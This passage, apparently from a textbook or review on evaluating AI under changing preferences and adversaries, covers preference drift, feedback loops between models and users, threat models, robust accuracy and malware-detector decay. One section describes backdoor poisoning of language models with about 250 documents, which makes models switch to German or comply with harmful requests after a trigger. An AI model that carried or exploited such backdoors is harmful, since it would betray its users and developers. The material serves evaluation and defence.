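The formula has no term for time. Suppose 80% of annotators preferred answer A in the older half of the data, but only 40% did in the newer half. Across the whole dataset, 60% preferred A, so the fitted model scores A about 0.41 higher than B, although most annotators now prefer B. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it a widely recognised problem that current training methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone.

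*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than saying what they themselves want. A reward model can therefore go out of date when annotators come to see harm differently or when the developer rewrites the standard.

### How steady one person's judgments are

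Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral judgments vary over a few days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

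Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match their usual answer:

response stability = times they chose their usual answer / times they saw the case

Someone who completes five sessions sees each repeated case ten times. If they choose patient A eight times, their response stability is 0.8 and their instability is 20%. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, but someone who chose by coin toss would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

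Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across cases. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were more evenly balanced.

Model stability measures whether a person seems to weigh the features in the same way from one session to another. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the patients' features. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance:

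model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Each session's model is based on only 60 choices, so models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's views never changed.

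The researchers next trained AI models to predict the choices. Error rates were higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained separately on each person's answers, and 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's. Despite its smaller gap, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

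Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person picks patient A 80% of the time when shown the same case repeatedly, a model that sees only the case can't average more than 80% accuracy on it. But for the people who were unstable on both measures, errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. This happened with training data from three of the four sessions tested.

The study lasted two weeks at most, and people who finished all five sessions took about eight days on average. It therefore shows instability in individuals, not change in a culture. If as many people switch from A to B as from B to A, individual answers change but the majority view stays the same. A culture can also change without anyone changing their mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people form their core values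 early in life, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

A person makes a considered change when they learn something or think again, and would stand by the new answer. Answers also vary because of tiredness, inattention or chance, and this variation is noise. A developer would usually want a model to follow considered changes and average out noise, but often can't tell from the choices alone which is which. In the kidney study, the people with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them.

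Response stability can't separate the two either, because it ignores the order of the answers. Here are two invented people who saw one case twice in each of three sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Response stability | Pairs that differ within a session | Pairs that differ between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes their mind | A, A | A, A | B, B | 0.67 | 0 of 3 | 8 of 12 |
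| Wavers | A, B | A, A | B, A | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 12 |

Both people score 0.67. The first never disagrees with themselves within a session but often does between sessions, which is the pattern a real change would produce. The second disagrees with themselves as often within a session as between sessions. One case is too little to classify anyone, so an evaluator would pool many cases and check whether people disagree with themselves more between sessions than within them.

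To apply this to moderation, the evaluator could show participants 60 posts per session, repeat some posts within and across sessions, and space the sessions over several months. After the last session, participants would see pairs of their own conflicting answers and say which they stand by and why. Asking for reasons earlier might make them answer more consistently.

The reasons people give for changing their judgments also need checking. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, so people may make up an explanation afterwards to justify their choice. An explanation is more convincing if it predicts how the person judges posts they haven't seen before. For example, someone who says they now regard a word as a slur should also flag unfamiliar posts that use it as one.

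People's answers can depend on how a question is worded and whether they have answered it before. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds were identical. The evaluator should keep the wording fixed for the whole study and add some new participants at every session. If only the returning participants' answers change, taking the test before probably changed them.

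Measuring cultural drift requires a study that runs for years. The evaluator would give the same posts each year to a new random sample, recruited in the same way, and to a fixed panel of people. Suppose 300 of 500 people call a post hateful in the first year and 350 of another 500 do so five years later. That 10-point rise is a little over three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but samples of this size would usually miss a 3-point rise. If the panel's answers haven't changed, younger people replacing older ones may explain the rise. Comparing people who were the same age in different years helps to check that younger people aren't simply adopting older people's views as they age. Differences between countries at one time, such as those in the hate-speech labels from five countries, can't replace these measurements over time.

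### Which judgments should a model follow?

Even a perfect record of how judgments changed wouldn't settle which ones a model should follow. One option is to keep using the judgments people made at training time. Because these are fixed, everyone can inspect them, organised campaigns can't change them, and the system seems to have no incentive to change people's minds. But this option holds people to views they may no longer have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

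They also show that giving a system a fixed target doesn't always remove its incentive to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Another option is to follow people's current judgments. Overriding the people who live with a decision now seems disrespectful, but a system that can influence them may be able to change their judgments more easily than satisfy them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is positive from the third recommendation onwards, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them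 will convert him. A moderation classifier doesn't plan ahead like this, but its decisions still affect which posts people see and perhaps what they come to consider normal.

The remaining option is to follow the judgments people would endorse on reflection, with better information and more time. It is attractive because it discounts the effects of tiredness, false beliefs and manipulation while leaving room for people to improve their views. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this kind for AI in 2004, and Kanwal and Tran also want AI systems to support changes that people endorse on reflection.

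Nobody can observe these judgments directly, and someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences can change without their becoming better informed, as when they take up a new way of life, drift into new tastes, or lower their hopes to fit oppressive circumstances. In these cases, more information won't settle whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

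Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal versions of these and related targets. Each either risked rewarding a system for influencing people in undesirable ways or could be so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. This is mostly a problem for assistants that work with someone for years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system with a narrow task should follow standards suited to that task. For moderation, current judgments are therefore a reasonable default, provided the developer averages out noise and checks for organised manipulation. People still have to debate what the standard should be.

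### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for whether a model can learn how moral views change and anticipate further changes. The tests draw on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. The researchers further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of those centuries. They summarized each model's answers to a questionnaire on moral dilemmas, values and worldviews as 19 numbers.

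An AI system then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, in chronological order. In the Follow test, it scores well if its profile is close to that of the current century. In Predict, its profile also has to be close to those of later centuries. In Coevolve, the stand-in learns from the AI's answers as well as from the next century, and the score depends on how close the stand-in stays to the later course of history.

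Qiu and colleagues compared systems that learn each century's preferences with systems that extend the trend in preferences from earlier centuries. They trained both kinds with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The table gives the best score for each approach.

| Test | Full marks | RLHF, current preferences | RLHF, extended trend | DPO, current preferences | DPO, extended trend |
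|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predict | 45 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

With RLHF, extending the trend helped a lot on the first two tests, but the best score on the Predict test came from a system that made no predictions. Some of the low RLHF scores also reflect training runs that damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

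The models standing in for people of the past are the weak point, because they were built on Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Levine and colleagues, by contrast, trained talkie from scratch on text from before 1931. When asked about God and the king, the larger 13th-century model answered that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God", which reads like a modern encyclopedia. Another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into present-day English, which may have changed some of the views expressed in them.

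Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent. On some groups of questions, the profiles were similar across all nine centuries. A model that never updated might therefore do well on Follow, but the main results include no such model for comparison. Almost all the texts are in English, so the tests cover little of the world's moral history.

A deeper objection is that predicted change need not be improvement. Predict and Coevolve reward closeness to the views of later centuries, and Qiu and colleagues call this a "measure of progress". Yet support for compulsory sterilisation grew in the United States and parts of Europe in the early 20th century. A system that extended that trend in 1925 would have recommended more sterilisation, and for a while its forecast would have been right. Scoring later views as better assumes a direction of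 progress, though Qiu and colleagues say they make no such assumption. They also note that extending old trends can't produce new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much of past progress. The tests can show whether a system keeps up with changing views, but people still have to judge whether the change is good.

### When models feed old views back to users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models may slow or stop changes in people's views, as well as lag behind them. A language model learns opinions from people and repeats them to users, who take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. Developers then train the next model on what those users write, so everyone ends up counting the same evidence several times.

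Qiu and colleagues prove a threshold for this effect in a simple mathematical model. One AI exchanges beliefs about an unknown number with N − 1 people, each of whom also makes their own noisy measurements. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group settles on a false value, however many measurements its members go on to make. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the result depends on λ₁ staying the same as the group grows. If the AI gives each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01 and they give it 0.9, the product is 0.9 and the group finds the truth. The paper acknowledges that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

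In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised the group's views and passed them back. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme of the range of opinion. This shows the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence.

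The evidence from real users is mixed. WildChat contains about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, held through a third-party website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches to a new model version that they could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

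Switching versions may change what people use a chatbot for, and what they ask about is only a rough guide to what they believe. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a separate study of chat logs, found that users kept making new kinds of request but settled early into a few ways of phrasing them, so habit can narrow one part of a conversation and not another. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops happened and call for randomised experiments.

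The evidence is better for one half of the loop, the influence of models on what people write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that rewriting text with language models makes it more uniform in style and also changes its conclusions. Whether this produces one shared norm may depend on the product. In the mathematical model of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers converge on a single norm or on separate personal ones, depending on whether they share an assistant and whether it learns from them.

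A personal assistant could still tie each user to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose surroundings change at a steady speed v. The user adapts at rate w, while an assistant pulls them with strength α towards its record of their past values and updates that record at rate λ. The user's lag behind their surroundings settles at

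lag = v (α + λ) / (λ w)

With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24. These figures are calculated from equations, not measured in people. In the model, keeping up with surrounding norms is a benefit, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting those norms is sometimes a moral necessity.

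If a model shapes people's views, collecting fresh labels may not be enough to correct it when it becomes outdated, because annotators may repeat the views they got from it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodic retraining. An evaluator can test for the short-term part of this effect by hiding the model's verdict from a random half of the annotators. If the annotators who see the verdict agree with the model more often than those who don't, the verdict is influencing their labels.

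## Testing against deliberate manipulation

A model's accuracy on past data is weak evidence of how it will handle manipulation. An evaluator therefore has to specify what an adversary can do, then search for the model's worst result within those limits.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes the adversary that a test simulates. Without one, "robust" has no definite meaning, since any model fails against someone who can rewrite its parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifying attacks by the stage at which the adversary acts and by the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A test also needs exact limits on the permitted changes and on the adversary's budget. The table gives an invented example for an app store that screens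 uploads for malware.

| Line | Entry for the app store's malware detector |
|---|---|
| Stage | In use, and also in training if the store learns from uploaded apps |
| Goal | Get a malicious app accepted |
| Knowledge | The general kind of detector, but not its parameters |
| Access | Can upload apps and see whether the store accepts them |
| Permitted changes | Anything that leaves the malicious function working |
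| Budget | 200 uploads and a month of work |

An adversary can poison a model by altering its training data, or attempt evasion by altering inputs to the finished model. In a backdoor attack, the adversary does both, first adding training examples that cause the model to malfunction when an input contains a certain trigger, then later putting that trigger in an input.

Vassilev and colleagues sort an adversary's goals by what the attack damages. An attack on availability denies other users reliable service, an attack on integrity makes the model give the wrong answers the adversary wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative models they add misuse, or getting around the developer's restrictions. They list the adversary's possible capabilities as control of the training data, the model, its source code or its inputs, and query access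 to the model. They also record whether a poisoner can choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

In a white-box test, the adversary knows everything about the system, including its defences. In a black-box test, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. Grey-box tests cover the cases in between. Few real adversaries have full knowledge, but white-box tests are still useful because they show the worst case. Keeping a model secret also gives limited protection, since inputs that mislead one model often mislead another.

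The hardest part of designing the test is choosing which changes to permit. Image researchers usually allow a tiny change to every pixel, which is easy to define but may not be what real adversaries do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 manipulated samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made simple edits, not the mathematically optimised changes that most academic tests use. A detector could therefore score well on an academic test and still miss these pages.

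### The min-max objective and robust accuracy

Ordinary training minimises the average error, but training and testing against an adversary use a different objective:

min_θ E_(x, y)∼P [ max_x′∈A(x) L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- f_θ(x′) is the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to an altered input x′.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from the correct answer y.
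- A(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows the adversary to make from x, usually including x itself.
- The maximum is the adversary's move, which is to pick the altered input with the highest loss.
- E averages these worst cases over inputs and answers from the distribution P.
- The minimum is the developer's move, which is to pick the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

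Robust accuracy applies the same idea to a finished model:

robust accuracy = share of test examples (x, y) for which f_θ(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

A single permitted change that causes an error is enough to make an example count as a failure. Accuracy under random noise is much more forgiving, because it averages over the permitted changes instead of looking for the worst one. These invented figures show how three models can change places:

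| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with random noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **95%** | 80% | 5% |
| B | 91% | **90%** | 20% |
| C | 84% | 82% | **60%** |

Model A performs best on clean inputs, B under noise and C against an adversary. Few of the permitted changes to an input cause B to make an error, but most inputs have at least one that does. If one permitted change in 100,000 causes an error, a tester who tries 100 random changes has about a 0.1% chance of finding an error. An adversary needs only one such change and can search for it instead of trying changes at random.

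Real models show the same pattern. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The adversary may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. A classifier with ordinary training gets 94.78% of the unaltered pictures right but has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which nobody designs to fool the model, and the top model there gets 92.78% right.

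### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Testers can't try every permitted change to a picture, so they search for changes that make the model fail. They may miss some, so the robust accuracy they report is an upper limit on the true figure. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower limit for some models. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true figure lies between them. The tradeoff is a low ordinary accuracy of 44.73%.

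When developers all test against the same known attacks, their defences may stop those attacks and few others. A defence may also prevent a particular search method from finding a model's errors without removing them. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers who adapted their tests to each defence defeated 13 published defences in one study and ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs in another.

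RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks, on every model and also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. These were some of its CIFAR-10 results in April 2026:

| Rank | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, fixed attacks | Robust accuracy, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
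| 16 | 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 94 | 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The second model would rank first on the fixed attacks alone, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which ranks models by those attacks, calls it the most robust. For most models, the two figures are equal or nearly equal. This may mean that the fixed attacks found almost every weakness, or that nobody has searched much harder for others. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to contribute adaptive tests for this reason.

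Progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed. The leader has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for a well-known defence from 2018, but the April 2026 list contained no model from after 2024. The list doesn't show whether researchers have run out of ideas or moved on to other problems, such as attacks on language models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader had a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

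Making a model robust usually also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a much larger collection. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no accuracy figure existed for the same one. With only exact matches, the gap was similar on CIFAR-10 (7.9 points) but fell from 17.5 to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

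### What a credible report contains

Each robust accuracy score applies to one attack budget, and two models with the same score at one budget can have very different scores at twice that budget. A credible report therefore plots robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change, and again against the number of queries or the amount of computation. Query curves should extend to at least 1,000 queries, since Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than that.

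For a system that blocks attacks, the number of attempts matters as much as the percentage it blocks. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. An adversary who learns from each refusal will probably do better. Large numbers of attempts are realistic. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020.

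Evaluators should also report the false-alarm rate, because a detector that blocks everything misses no attacks. In *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemini 3 Pro judged Windows programs from records of their behaviour. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the legitimate programs. If 1% of the programs on a network were malicious, these rates would produce about ten correct alarms and 87 false ones per 1,000 programs. Evaluators should measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, at the same setting they used in the attack tests. Otherwise a developer could report detection at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one.

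Finally, people who didn't build the defence should try to break it. Vassilev and colleagues also want developers to attack their own defences, but acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and that many published evaluations are weaker as a result. If outside testers find no successful attacks, that is weak evidence when they had only a few hours and a list of old attacks, so a report should say what they knew, how much time and access they had, and whether they could change their methods after seeing how the defence worked.

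### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Language models learn from web text that almost anyone can add to. Earlier research on poisoning this training data usually assumed an adversary controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so bigger models seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

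The harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. At the 0.1% share assumed in earlier work, an adversary would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

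In other experiments, too, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the result held even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

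"Near-constant" slightly overstates the main result, because the researchers tried only three document counts. The number of documents needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without the experiments detecting it. Even then, it would have grown far less than the training data, which grew more than twentyfold.

The study has more important limits as evidence about real systems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model was small by current standards, and harmful behaviour that involves many steps may take more examples to teach. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so the study doesn't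 measure how hard it would be to get them past a developer's filters.

An evaluator should state how much data an attacker could poison as a number of documents, not as a percentage of the training data. Normal test scores can't rule out a backdoor, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. Part of the defence is therefore knowing where the training data came from and who could have changed it.

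### Propaganda written for machines

Some propagandists may already be trying to influence training data. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and have few human readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project suggested that the articles were meant for web crawlers and the AI systems trained on the text they collect, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

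The network's output is well documented, but its effect is disputed. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put their own questions to four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on subjects that better sources hardly covered. They concluded that gaps in reliable information explain the results better than successful grooming does.

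The two tests used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Questions about obscure claims from the network will turn up its articles more often than questions about the war in general. Chatbots that search the web may also have found the articles while answering, without anyone having poisoned their training data. Testing the same models with search switched off would help show whether the articles reached them through search or training.

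The poisoning experiments don't settle the dispute either. Nothing else in the training data contradicts what a model learns about a rare trigger phrase, whereas thousands of accurate reports contradict a false claim about a well-known event. A few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to make a model respond to the trigger but have no measurable effect on what it says about the event.

### Malware detectors and TESSERACT

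Malware detection provides the best long-term record of drift caused by adversaries. Malware developers often revise their programs in response to detectors, so a detector's failures influence which programs it has to classify next.

By 2018 the problem looked almost solved. Published detectors of Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags:

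F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic tests had inflated these scores. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The legitimate and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
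- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. For Android they chose 10%, within published estimates of 6% to 18.8%.

The last rule matters because the share of malware in a test can greatly change a detector's score. The 0.99 came from the detector MaMaDroid, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. A detector that flagged every app in that test would score 0.92. If 10% of the apps were malware, it would score 0.18.

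Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained detectors on the first year and tested them on each month of the next two. To summarise the monthly scores, they introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × sum over k = 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, so the AUT is 1.75 / 3 = 0.58. A detector that scored 0.58 every month would have the same AUT, so the monthly curve should appear beside the AUT.

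MaMaDroid scored 0.83 on a random split with a realistic share of malware, but its AUT over the 24 later months was 0.32. DREBIN, an older detector, scored 0.91 on the random split and had an AUT of 0.58. A neural network that used DREBIN's features had the highest AUT, 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. Someone choosing by the published scores would have picked MaMaDroid, which did worst of the three on future apps.

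Newer research confirms the decline but gives very different estimates of its size. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A standard detector based on decision trees had an F1 of 91.6% on in-distribution apps, 40.3% on somewhat later ones and 35.7% on the latest. Results for the later apps varied widely, with spreads of 32 and 24 points around those averages. The detector's AUC fell much less, from 98.4% to 82.3% on the somewhat later apps and 84.0% on the latest, so it still usually gave malware a higher risk score than legitimate apps. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from a score cutoff that no longer suited the later data, or from a change in the share of malware.

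Saul and colleagues found a much smaller loss on Windows programs. The F1 of a detector that examines a program's code without running it fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Their own system, which also uses records of what programs do when they run, stayed at 0.975. Malware developers can change how a program looks fairly easily, but it is harder to change what it does without spoiling the attack.

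Some of this drift has causes other than evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) distinguishes attempts to evade detection from bug fixes, new functions and changes in software development tools. It also cites a study of Android apps in which changes in legitimate apps had very little effect on a detector's performance. So the decline in performance comes mostly from changes in malware, but nobody has shown how many of those changes are attempts to evade detection.

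*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

### When people respond to a rule

Bank customers, students and job applicants also change their behaviour when a model judges them, usually without breaking any law. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game. An institution announces a rule f, which gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximises

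f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The institution wants to judge people by their original features, but it sees only the altered ones.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true credit score is at least 60. Applicants can raise their score without becoming more likely to repay, and each point costs them a tenth of what the loan is worth to them. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 will pay to reach it, and the lender will accept them by mistake. If the cutoff is 70, only people with true scores of at least 60 will reach it, so the lender accepts the right people. But a qualified applicant with a true score of 62 then has to spend 80% of the loan's value to reach the cutoff.

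The lender found the right cutoff because it knew the cost of raising a score. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a certain simple form, and proved that the problem can be computationally intractable when they don't. They also assumed that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. In practice, some people will misunderstand it and others can't afford to respond. And applicants who raise their scores by paying off debts may become safer borrowers, in which case the lender shouldn't treat the change as manipulation.

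Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the general case in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model, but a traffic forecast changes the traffic because drivers avoid the roads where it predicts delays.

Suppose a forecast of θ minutes for a road leads to an actual average of 60 − 0.5θ minutes. If the first forecast is 60, enough drivers stay away that the journey takes 30. After retraining, the forecast is 30 and the journey takes 45. Further rounds of retraining give journeys of 37.5 and 41.25 minutes, and the forecasts settle at 40, where they match the actual average. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the average was 60 − 1.2θ, forecasts starting at 30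 would go to 24, 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9, and the swings would keep growing.

They proved that repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes. With squared error in the traffic example, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. It was 0.5 in the stable case and 1.2 in the unstable one. A stable model isn't always the best one, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict.

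These results show a weakness in every test on old data, including TESSERACT's. The malware developers of 2015 and 2016 were reacting to the detectors in use at the time, not to the ones Pendlebury and colleagues trained later. Malware developers have much more reason to study a detector that runs on millions of phones, so its performance could fall faster than its AUT suggests. To measure how adversaries respond to a new model, the company deploying it could release it in a random half of its markets and compare how the inputs change in each half. The comparison would understate the effect if the same adversaries work in both halves and apply what they learn in one to the other.

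## Comparing models and finding the cause of a drop

One model can lose more accuracy than another just because it started with more, and two models can lose the same amount for different reasons. An evaluator therefore has to compare each loss with the usual loss for a model with that starting accuracy, and then work out what caused it.

### ImageNetV2

For about a decade, the standard test of image classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Developers had tuned so many models on the same test photos that the scores might have become too high. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They gathered photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, paid crowd workers to confirm what each one showed, and kept 10,000.

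Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Chance can't explain the drop, because a test of 10,000 photos is accurate to within about one point. Too much tuning on the old photos is also unlikely to be the cause. Recent models had been tuned on them more, so they should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. The models recovered almost all of their original accuracy when the new test included only the easiest candidate photos.

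A later paper, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), found a flaw in how the researchers had matched the two sets. They wanted photos that crowd workers recognised as often as the originals, but they could only estimate that rate from a few workers' answers. A photo that eight out of ten workers recognise may be one that 70% of people would recognise. If the pool contains many unclear photos, more of the chosen photos will have rates that are overestimated than underestimated, which makes the new set harder than the estimates indicate. Part of the drop therefore comes from how the researchers built the test.

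### Accuracy on the line

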